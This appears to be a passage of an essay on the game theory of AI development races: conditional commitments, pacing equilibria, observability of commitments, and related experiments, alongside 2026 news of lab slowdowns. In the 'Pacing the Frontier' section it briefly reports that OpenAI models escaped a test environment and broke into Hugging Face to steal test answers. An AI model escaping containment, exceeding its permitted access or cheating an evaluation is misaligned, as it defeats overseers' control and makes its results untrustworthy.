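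Two months later Anthropic slowed down on its own. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in an essay that also asked Congress for rules on the pace of AI development. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

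In Gan's model, if a six-week delay made one of three equal labs finish six weeks later than the others, that lab's chance of winning the prize would fall only from 33 to about 31 percent. Investors do not seem to have been alarmed, since Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, which is a much smaller sacrifice than a matching delay would be. A few days were not enough to show whether any rival would also slow down.

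### Racing for small stakes

Experiments can show how people respond to a rival's restraint, though only in much simpler races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired people online to play rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

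Unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk. A winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

In this game, one player's restraint gives the other a strong incentive to cheat. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 percent, and one player always chooses safe development. If the other player does the same, each earns 59. If the other player makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the race outright, faces only a 10 percent chance of losing everything, and expects to earn about 99. The player who stayed safe gets 8.6.

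The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The results supported neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions. People chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. In a version the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, people chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time.

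Among the other patterns they looked for, the clearest was that players tended to follow their rivals. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. This is some evidence against the sceptics, since it suggests that people may also return restraint. But the researchers did not make anyone play safe, so they could not show that one player's choice caused the other's. In their preplanned analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

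The evidence for the effect in the study's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the pattern tended to reverse, with those in front more likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that a leader's restraint would make a rival more cautious by letting it catch up. It also leaves out the shared danger that gives AI companies a reason to hold back in Gan's model.

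In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same race. In the first five rounds, the seven models they compared chose unsafe development between 17 and 83 percent of the time. The effect of falling behind depended on the instructions as well as the model. In races with three to five players, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the researchers told it to act as an executive with a high tolerance for risk, the figures were 50 percent in last place and 63 percent in the lead.

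Some models may not have understood the game well enough for their choices to mean much. Pham and colleagues tested whether another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round had changed the players' positions and scores only 22 percent of the time.

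## The view that only conditional commitments restrain rivals

Anthropic's original policy required it to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. A first mover can instead make a conditional commitment, promising to hold back only if its rivals do too. In the duopoly, a leader that unconditionally limits itself to 3 units earns 13.5, because the entrant responds by making 4.5. Suppose the leader instead promises to make 3 units if the entrant makes 3, and 4 if the entrant makes more. The entrant can then earn 18 by matching the leader, or at most 16 by exceeding it, so it makes 3 units and the leader also earns 18.

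The threat in this offer is credible, since 4 is the leader's best reply to 4. The promise is harder to believe, because once the entrant has settled on 3, the leader would earn 20.25 by making 4.5. In a race that lasts for years, the entrant's ability to respond can give the leader a reason to keep its word.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange as a sign that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did the same.

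### A safety threshold that moves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total distance it has covered.

A safety threshold is the most capability the world can handle, given the state of safety research and institutions. It advances at a steady speed *g*, which is less than 1, so a firm that races eventually passes it. A firm that paces stays at the threshold, advancing at speed *g*.

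The danger depends only on the more advanced firm's position. There is none while that firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard stays the same or rises as the gap widens. During a pause, the danger continues until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a proportional rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

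In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is 1/2 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time. The unit is arbitrary. If it is 30 years, the discount rate is 10 percent a year, and a hazard of 0.5 is a risk of about 1.7 percent a year.

### Three levels of danger

The hazard can grow during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as an "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value to the firms as the actual, changing hazard does.

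If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, which equals 1. If both pace, profits grow at half that rate and the firms face no danger. Racing together is therefore better for both when the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 0.5. No promise to pace forever would hold in this range, because either firm would do even better by racing alone, with the same risk as in a joint race and a slower rival taking less of its profit.

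The second cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. Slowing to the speed of the threshold removes the danger but reduces the leader's profit growth by (1 − *g*)α, which equals 1. The rival's progress does the same harm whether or not the leader slows, so the leader gains from slowing alone only if the effective hazard is above 1.

Between 0.5 and 1, each firm would rather both slow down than both race, but neither wants to slow down if its rival always races. The width of this range is (1 − *g*)β, which is what a firm gains when its rival slows down. If rivals did not hurt each other's profits, the range would disappear, and a firm would slow down alone whenever slowing together was worthwhile.

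Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing at all times is an equilibrium up to a hazard of 1, and that a plan to pace is an equilibrium from 0.5 upwards. So only racing works below 0.5, both work in between, and only pacing survives above 1. (The result for low hazards is slightly weaker than this summary. It rules out permanent pacing from a level start, but it would rule out every alternative to racing only if the discount rate and the hazard added up to more than 5.)

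Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* were 0.9 and the hazard above the threshold were constant, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

### A leader that slows alone

Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is on the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. In this example, the leader earns about 35 percent more than the rival. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold while the rival keeps racing, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's profits do not grow until then, because the rival's progress cancels out its own.

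If both firms race once they are level, the leader's slowdown is worth 0.3396 for each unit of profit it was earning at the start, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the beginning. The leader avoids danger for a while, but it gives up its lead and ends up in the same race. If the rival joined the leader in pacing once they were level, the slowdown would be worth about 0.370. Fudenberg and Koh give the first two figures, which assume a rival that always races, and the rest of this table is calculated from their formulas.

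| Effective hazard | Leader races throughout | Leader slows, rival always races | Leader slows, rival paces once level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 |

At a hazard of 0.9, the leader's decision depends entirely on what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

Even when pacing succeeds, the first mover loses its lead, because it waits while the laggard races until the firms are level. A laggard could not achieve the same thing by slowing down first, because the danger depends only on the firm in front.

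A leader that is far enough ahead will refuse to slow down. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader on the threshold would rather race forever than slow down and wait if its lead is more than about 0.29, at which point it earns about 2.4 times as much as its rival. Similarly, in Stafford and Trager's model, a leader three discoveries ahead would not share its technology.

### The threat to race forever

Fudenberg and Koh also study a simple threat in which both firms pace until one leaves the threshold, after which both race forever. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, pacing from a level start is worth 0.4 to each firm. A firm that speeds up gets only 0.345, because its rival immediately does the same.

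The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races, as long as the hazard never exceeds 1. Selten's chain store, by contrast, lost money whenever it carried out its threat of a price war. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the hazard stays at or below 1, the threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each firm always prefers joint pacing to joint racing.

But the threat is to race forever, even after a small departure. Soon after such a departure, both firms would still do better by returning to the threshold, so they would have good reason to renegotiate. A firm that expected this would have less to fear from speeding up. The original pacing plan avoids this problem because it has no lasting punishment. Whichever firm is behind catches up, and then both pace again.

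If the firms are patient enough, the threat can also sustain a less safe arrangement in which they take turns, one racing while the other waits. Each firm then earns more than it would from pacing, but both accept a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid. Conditional commitments can enforce any of several bargains, and the firms have no reason to choose the one that is best for everyone else.

### Unequal stakes and more rivals

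The condition for pacing has to hold for every firm. Suppose the second firm has a protected home market, so its rival's progress lowers its profits at a rate of only 0.2 instead of 1. It then prefers joint pacing only when the hazard is at least 0.9. If the hazard is 0.8, the first firm would gain 0.043 per unit of its current profit from joint pacing, while the second would lose 0.024. The second firm therefore races, and the first does best to race too.

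If the two firms start with equal profits, the first could in principle compensate the second for holding back and still come out ahead. But it would then face the usual difficulty of convincing its rival that the payments will continue.

With more than two firms, a single unwilling one can end the arrangement, because the danger to all of them depends on the fastest firm. But a larger number of firms need not make restraint impossible. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that stop can never restart, and each sees immediately when another has stopped. Once the danger is high enough, the last firm still running would choose to stop. The second-last firm can therefore stop safely, knowing that the last will follow, and the same reasoning extends back through any number of firms. In one two-firm example, competition pushes the technology at most 15 percent further than a firm would take it if its rival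 had never started.

This reasoning depends on trust. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn of a stop only after a delay and suspect that their rival might not stop under any circumstances. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. The suspicion that the chain store liked fighting helped to deter entrants, but here a similar suspicion destroys cooperation. More rivals make the problem worse, because if each independently has a 5 percent chance of being unstoppable, the chance that at least one is rises from 5 percent with one rival to about 19 percent with four.

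More rivals also make speeding up more tempting. In Gan's model, the reduction in hazard needed for a racing lab to accept a month's delay is 0.050 with two labs, 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs and 81 percent with four. Gan's labs cannot change speed to punish a rival, so the figures show how much temptation a threat would have to overcome, but not whether it would succeed.

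### Does greater danger help?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard makes restraint easier to sustain. Tan (2026) concludes the opposite in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the first advanced AI deployed has an even chance of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses 1,000. If there is no catastrophe, the side that deployed it gains 100 and the other gets nothing. The average payoff is −450 for going first and −500 for going second. If each side would lose 10,000 in the catastrophe, the averages are −4,950 and −5,000. Going first is better by 50 in both cases, because the catastrophe hurts both sides equally no matter who causes it. Tan calls the range in which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region" and finds that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

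The comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys, which would be worth 0 to each side. Tan omits this deliberately because he thinks that once a race is under way, each side has to treat its rival's acceleration as given. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the sides choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

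The main question is therefore whether the rival's speed still depends on the leader's. If it does, a greater shared danger gives both sides more reason to keep a conditional bargain. If the rival will deploy regardless, the leader cannot prevent the catastrophe by waiting, so a worse catastrophe gives the leader no more reason to wait. The remarks by Hassabis and Amodei suggest that some AI companies would respond to restraint by others, although they gave up nothing by saying so at a conference.

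### Anthropic's three conditional terms

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not, it added an appendix of commitments that depend on what those competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It says this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

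| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and is clearly ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Its competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed |
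| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated to about twice its earlier pace for reasons that probably include automated research.

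On its own, the first term resembles a leader's plan to slow down until its rival catches up and then race. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, that plan was worth 0.3396, less than racing throughout. The second term can improve on this because in it Anthropic tells rivals that it will be careful after they catch up if they are careful too. Together, the two terms come fairly close to the pacing plan.

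But neither of the terms that can require a delay applies in a close race where at least one serious competitor is careless, because Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful rivals. This is consistent with the theory, in which the prospect of a race is the penalty for carelessness. However, a rival gets no promise in return for its own caution unless every other relevant competitor is also cautious. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the second term would apply only about a third of the time.

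The third term is the least demanding for Anthropic because it covers only safeguards that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply as its competitor did, and it doesn't require a delay.

A conditional commitment also needs a condition that outsiders can check. Anthropic calls its terms "necessarily high-level and limited" and says it will often lack the information to know whether they apply, and will then use its best judgment. It has also found the threshold for automated research hard to define, and revised the definition in April and July 2026. A rival deciding whether to slow down therefore has to predict both whether Anthropic will keep its word and how it will interpret the evidence.

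### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By September, the statement had 1,386 signatures.

The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

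The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and they did not promise to slow down if others did. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause but wanted to make one possible later. The statement is therefore a request for the means to make conditional commitments, such as ways to verify that a rival has slowed down.

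Axios described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if it is certain that the other will slow down, so reassurance is useless without enforcement. But Hassabis and Amodei described a situation in which each company would slow down if it were sure the others would too, so verification might be enough. The signers said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", which fits either description.

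Nolan called the statement's language careful and "slightly vague". The vagueness probably made it easier for employees of rival companies to sign. But a company could endorse the statement and still refuse any particular limit, because the statement doesn't specify how dangerous AI would have to become, how much anyone should slow down, or who would decide.

### The incumbents' bargain

Critics also warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent companies and their profits. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz among them.

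The theory gives this objection some support. When the two firms in the duopoly each hold their output to 3 units, they are running a cartel, and their customers pay 6 instead of 4. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, the firms' expected payoffs are 16 percent higher if they pace than if they race. This calculation includes the danger to the firms but leaves out customers' longer wait for better products and the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. A company's enthusiasm for a joint slowdown is therefore poor evidence about whether the slowdown is good for the public.

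Competition law may also be an obstacle. Gan notes that even the regular meetings on safety standards planned under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns. He suggests that regulators could distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from those on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

In the two-firm model, pacing helps the weaker firm, because the leader waits while its rival catches up. The danger to competition comes from how the two firms would treat a third. If two leaders slow down, a newcomer can reach the frontier sooner and may then overtake them. The leaders could invite the newcomer to join the bargain or, as critics fear, ask the government to restrain it.

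The second option works less well when the newcomer is abroad. Axios reported that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, where developers of models that anyone can download are catching up. An American licence requirement could keep a small domestic company out of the race without slowing a Chinese one, so a bargain between incumbents could restrict the entrants that threaten it least.

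## Do entrants have to see the commitment?

A commitment affects entrants only through what they expect, so they need some way of learning about it. That is why Dow publicized its spare magnesium capacity, and why Ruble's railway builder gains by laying track where the neighbours can watch. But entrants rarely get a perfect view of what a first mover has done, and Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that even a slight imperfection in that view eliminates the first mover's whole advantage.

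### A small chance of misreading the leader

In Bagwell's example, a leader and an entrant each choose between two actions, S (for Stackelberg) and C (for Cournot). S is the leader's best commitment, and C is what both would choose if neither could see the other's choice. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Entrant plays S | Entrant plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
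| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The entrant always does best by matching the leader. The leader earns 1 more from C than from S, whatever the entrant does. If the entrant can see the leader's choice, the leader picks S, the entrant matches it, and the leader earns 5. If the entrant can't see the choice, it knows the leader will prefer C, so both play C and the leader earns 4.

Now suppose the entrant gets a report of the leader's choice that is right 99 percent of the time. If the leader were certain to play S, the entrant would know this and treat any report of C as an error, so it would play S whatever the report. But then the leader could switch to C without changing the entrant's choice and earn 6 instead of 5, so the entrant would be wrong to count on S.

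If the leader is certain to play C, the entrant again ignores the report and plays C, but this time the leader has no reason to change. This is the only equilibrium in which neither side randomises. The leader earns 4, the same as if the entrant had received no report.

The argument holds just as well if the report is wrong only one time in a million. If reports are never wrong, a report of C proves that the leader played C, and the entrant has to act on it. But when errors are possible, an entrant that is already certain what the leader played can treat any contradictory report as an error.

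### An equilibrium with some doubt in it

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which the players randomise. Bagwell had derived these equilibria for his example, but he drew his conclusion from the equilibrium without randomising. In one of the equilibria he left out, the leader plays S 99 percent of the time when reports are wrong 1 percent of the time.

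A report of C can then arise in two ways. Either the leader played S and the report is wrong, with probability 0.99 × 0.01, or the leader played C and the report is right, with probability 0.01 × 0.99. These probabilities are equal, so the entrant thinks S and C equally likely. Playing S instead of C would gain it 1 if the leader played S and lose it 1 if the leader played C, so it is indifferent between them. After a report of S, the entrant is almost sure that the report is right, and it plays S.

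The leader must also be indifferent between S and C, or it would not randomise. It is indifferent if the entrant plays S 49 percent of the time after a report of C. If the leader plays S, the entrant then plays S with a probability of 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.49, or about 0.995, and the leader earns 3 + 2 × 0.995, which is 4.99. If the leader plays C, the entrant plays S with a probability of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.49, or about 0.495, and the leader earns 4 + 2 × 0.495, which is also 4.99, so it keeps almost the whole value of its commitment either way.

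The same steps give the equilibrium for other error rates.

| Chance that the report is wrong | Leader plays S | Entrant plays S after a report of C | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 38% | 4.88 |
| 20% | 80% | 17% | 4.67 |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 4.50 |

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's example and found that this one exists if reports are right at least three quarters of the time. If they are less reliable, only Bagwell's equilibrium remains and the leader earns 4.

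This reply shows that the leader's advantage can survive a small error, but not that it will. Bagwell's equilibrium still exists, and so does a third, in which the leader plays S only 1 percent of the time and earns about 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory for choosing among equilibria, and it selects the one the leader prefers. But in that equilibrium the leader earns the same from S as from C, so it has no reason to play S 99 percent of the time rather than 50.

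*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that in games with several leaders and followers, small errors in observing commitments can eliminate some of the subgame-perfect equilibria. For almost all payoffs, at least one of the original outcomes survives with little change, but it may not be the one a particular leader wanted.

### Paying to look

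Entrants may also have to spend money or effort to find out what the leader has done. *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004) studies a follower that sees the leader's action perfectly if it pays a fee, and otherwise sees nothing. Várdy found that, however small the fee, the leader loses the whole value of commitment in every equilibrium where neither player randomises. An entrant that is already sure what the leader has done won't pay to check, and a leader that expects not to be watched goes back to the action it would choose if both moved at the same time.

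In Bagwell's example, randomising can again restore the leader's advantage. With a fee of 0.01, the leader plays S 99 percent of the time, while the entrant pays to look half the time and otherwise assumes S. The leader always earns 5 by playing S. It also averages 5 by playing C, since it earns 4 if the entrant looks and 6 if the entrant does not. The entrant gains 1 from looking in the one case in a hundred where the leader has played C, so its average gain from looking equals the fee.

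Randomising does not restore the value of commitment in the duopoly. The first firm would randomise only if two different outputs earned it the same profit, but an output halfway between them would always earn more, so it chooses a single output. The entrant can work out what that output is, so it does not pay the fee to check, and both firms go back to making 4. Even a fee of a thousandth therefore eliminates the 2 that the first firm would have gained from commitment.

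*The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) extends this result to many standard games, including price competition between firms selling different products. If looking at the leader's action reduces an entrant's payoff by a small amount, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the action were invisible. But Morgan and Várdy also found that commitment regains its value if the players are not perfectly rational, for instance if they sometimes make mistakes but seldom make ones that greatly reduce their payoffs. An entrant then has a reason to look, because the leader may have made a mistake.

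### Seeing everything or nothing

An entrant's ignorance does less harm to the first firm if the entrant can trust what it sees. Suppose the entrant in the duopoly has a 50 percent chance of seeing the first firm's output exactly, free of charge, and otherwise sees nothing. The first firm does not know whether the entrant has seen its output. An entrant that sees nothing expects an output of 4.8 and makes 3.6, its best reply. The first firm then expects to earn *q*(7.2 − 0.75*q*) if it makes *q* units. It earns the most by making 4.8, as the entrant expected.

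In general, if the entrant has a probability *p* of seeing the output, the first firm makes 12/(3 − *p*).

| Chance that the entrant sees the output | First firm makes | Entrant makes | First firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 25% | 4.36 | 3.82 | 16.66 |
| 50% | 4.8 | 3.6 | 17.28 |
| 75% | 5.33 | 3.33 | 17.78 |
| 100% | 6 | 3 | 18 |

The leader's advantage now shrinks gradually as its output becomes less likely to be seen, and at a 50% chance the leader keeps almost two thirds of it. Unlike the entrant in Bagwell's game, an entrant that has seen the output cannot dismiss what it saw as an error. The leader therefore always has some reason to make more than 4.

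With only two actions, the change is more abrupt. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) gives an example in which the leader earns 7 by committing if the follower has at least a 75 percent chance of seeing its action. If the chance is two thirds or less, the leader does not commit and earns 6. Between these figures, every equilibrium involves randomising.

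Giovanni Maggi showed in 1999 that, despite Bagwell's result, commitment can also keep some of its value under noisy observation if the leader's choice depends on something only the leader knows. If the first firm's costs vary and only it knows them, the entrant cannot predict the firm's output exactly, so even an unreliable report is of some use. If the costs and the errors in the reports both follow a bell curve, the first firm's average output is again 12/(3 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the variation in the reports that comes from real differences in output. When this share is 90 percent, the average is about 5.7.

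Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that entrants almost always have some doubt about a leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs. This doubt gives entrants a reason to observe the leader, which gives the leader a reason to commit. This is a good answer to the claim that any error in observation eliminates the leader's advantage, but the size of the doubt still matters. If an entrant is almost sure what the leader will do and its reports are full of errors, *p* is close to zero and so is the advantage. By this reasoning, observation should matter most early in a technology's life, when outsiders find the leader's plans hardest to predict.

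### What people do in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on 142 people at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their game closely resembled his, with payoffs in German marks, and nobody met the same opponent twice. In the versions with noise, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker and hid it in an envelope. The leader then drew one of 100 numbered chips to decide whether the experimenters would write the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower read this label, chose, and only then opened the envelope.

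Three groups of 40 played five rounds each, with different chances of a false label. Another 22 people played ten rounds with a 10 percent chance.

| Chance of a false label | Leaders choosing S in the first round | In the last round | In all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% |

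In Bagwell's equilibrium, leaders never choose S and followers play C whatever the label says. But when the label said S, followers replied with C in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5 percent). In the game without false labels, 10.4 percent of followers replied to S with C. Followers mostly believed the label, and leaders learned that they could rely on this. Leaders chose S more often with 1 percent noise than with none, which Huck and Müller attribute to boredom in the simpler game.

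The first round may be the better guide to a technology race, since a first mover rarely gets ten attempts against new opponents who open the envelope after each one. With a 10 percent chance of error, most leaders at first did what Bagwell predicted, a statistically significant difference from the game without noise. They learned only through experience that commitment would work.

Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002), in *Noisy leadership*, ran duopoly experiments in which followers either saw the leader's output perfectly or saw nothing. As the theory predicts, leaders gained more when followers had a better chance of seeing their output. But leaders did not fully use their advantage, because followers who saw a large output tended to produce slightly more than would have maximized their own profit. The researchers interpret this as punishment by people who thought an equal split was fair.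 Such punishment reduces the follower's profit far less than the leader's. Followers who saw nothing tried to predict the leader's output and responded well to their prediction, so being visible also exposed leaders to resentment.

Morgan and Várdy (2004), in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, let followers pay to see what the leader had done. Leaders kept most of the value of commitment when the fee was low and lost it when the fee was high. Followers sensibly looked less often as the fee rose, but this does not match the equilibrium in which players randomise. In Bagwell's example, the follower in that equilibrium looks half the time at any fee below 0.5, and a higher fee changes only how often the leader plays S.

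These experiments give little evidence that a tiny error or fee makes commitment worthless, but they suggest that leaders lose much of their advantage when errors are common and unfamiliar, or when looking is expensive. A first mover can reduce both problems by publishing what it has done in a form that entrants can check cheaply.

### How soon a rival notices a stop

In a long race, rivals may be late to learn what the leader has done. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh examine this problem for a commitment to stop permanently. In their model, the risk of disaster lasts as long as either of the two firms is still advancing.

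Once the technology is dangerous enough, a firm that stops can count on its rival to stop too, provided the rival immediately sees that it has stopped. A firm that stops earlier can't count on this, because its rival would still gain by going further alone.

A firm may learn that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the technology is already past the danger point and firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. The hazard rate of disaster is 1, so a race lasts one unit of time on average. Per unit of current profit, a firm's payoff is 10 if both firms stop immediately, 1.18 if both race until disaster, and 0.74 if it stops alone and its rival never notices.

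Stopping first therefore risks a small loss for a large possible gain. In this example, it is worthwhile if the average detection delay is less than 15 units of time. If the delay is longer, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, but stopping together is also an equilibrium, and both firms would much prefer it.

At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the limit of 15 units is 15 years, which is surprisingly long. The rival would have about a one-in-16 chance of noticing the stop before a disaster, but the prize is large enough to justify the risk. The limit is tighter when the technology is less dangerous, because racing is then less bad. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the average delay would have to be under 7 units.

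When detection is faster than this limit, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of the example. Each still prefers the other to stop first, because the second firm can pull slightly ahead before it learns that the first has stopped. Both may therefore continue for a while past the danger point. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

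### When faster news makes things worse

Faster detection can do harm if each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Two reasonable firms could both stop on a date they both expect, or one could stop first and the other could follow when it found out.

Faster news that a firm has stopped encourages each firm to stop first, because a reasonable rival will follow sooner. But it also makes a joint stop harder to sustain. On the date when both are expected to stop, a firm can keep racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped. The sooner confirmation comes, the less the firm risks by waiting, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

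Suppose, in the same example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable. If the average delay is more than about 2.3 units of time, reasonable firms can stop together, although racing until disaster is also an equilibrium. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it is below about 0.56, going first becomes worthwhile. Even with instant detection, the chance that two reasonable firms both race until disaster could be as high as 30 percent.

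A modest improvement in monitoring could thus rule out an agreement that worse monitoring would have allowed. But in the example, this happens only when each firm thinks its rival has about a 7 to 12 percent chance of being reasonable. If the firms trust each other more than that, faster detection never rules out stopping. The result therefore applies mainly to very hostile rivals, which limits its use as a general argument against transparency.

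### Progress that rivals cannot see

A firm that promises to slow down, rather than stop, also has to convince its rivals that it isn't secretly speeding up. In the pacing model of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms can hold back at the safety threshold because each would start racing if the other broke away. This arrangement works less well if a firm can develop a more capable model and keep it private. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it.

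The lag gives a cheat time to build a lead. In the earlier example with a constant hazard of 0.9, holding back is worth 0.4 for each unit of current profit. If the lag is *L*, speeding up in secret is worth

1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) × e^(−2.4*L*).

With no lag this is 0.345, as it was when the rival responded at once. It rises with the lag, towards about 0.417, and passes 0.4 when *L* is about 0.61, so restraint survives only if the lag is no longer than that. At that lag, the cheat would be about 0.3 ahead by the time its rival responded, and would earn about two and a half times as much as the rival from then on.

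The same method gives the longest lag that restraint can survive at other levels of danger.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which restraint survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

When the hazard is barely high enough to make restraint worthwhile, the firms have to see each other's progress almost immediately. At a hazard of 1 or more, they would hold back even if they could not see each other at all, because the danger alone deters them from speeding up. At a hazard of 0.9, a short lag in seeing each other's progress makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag.

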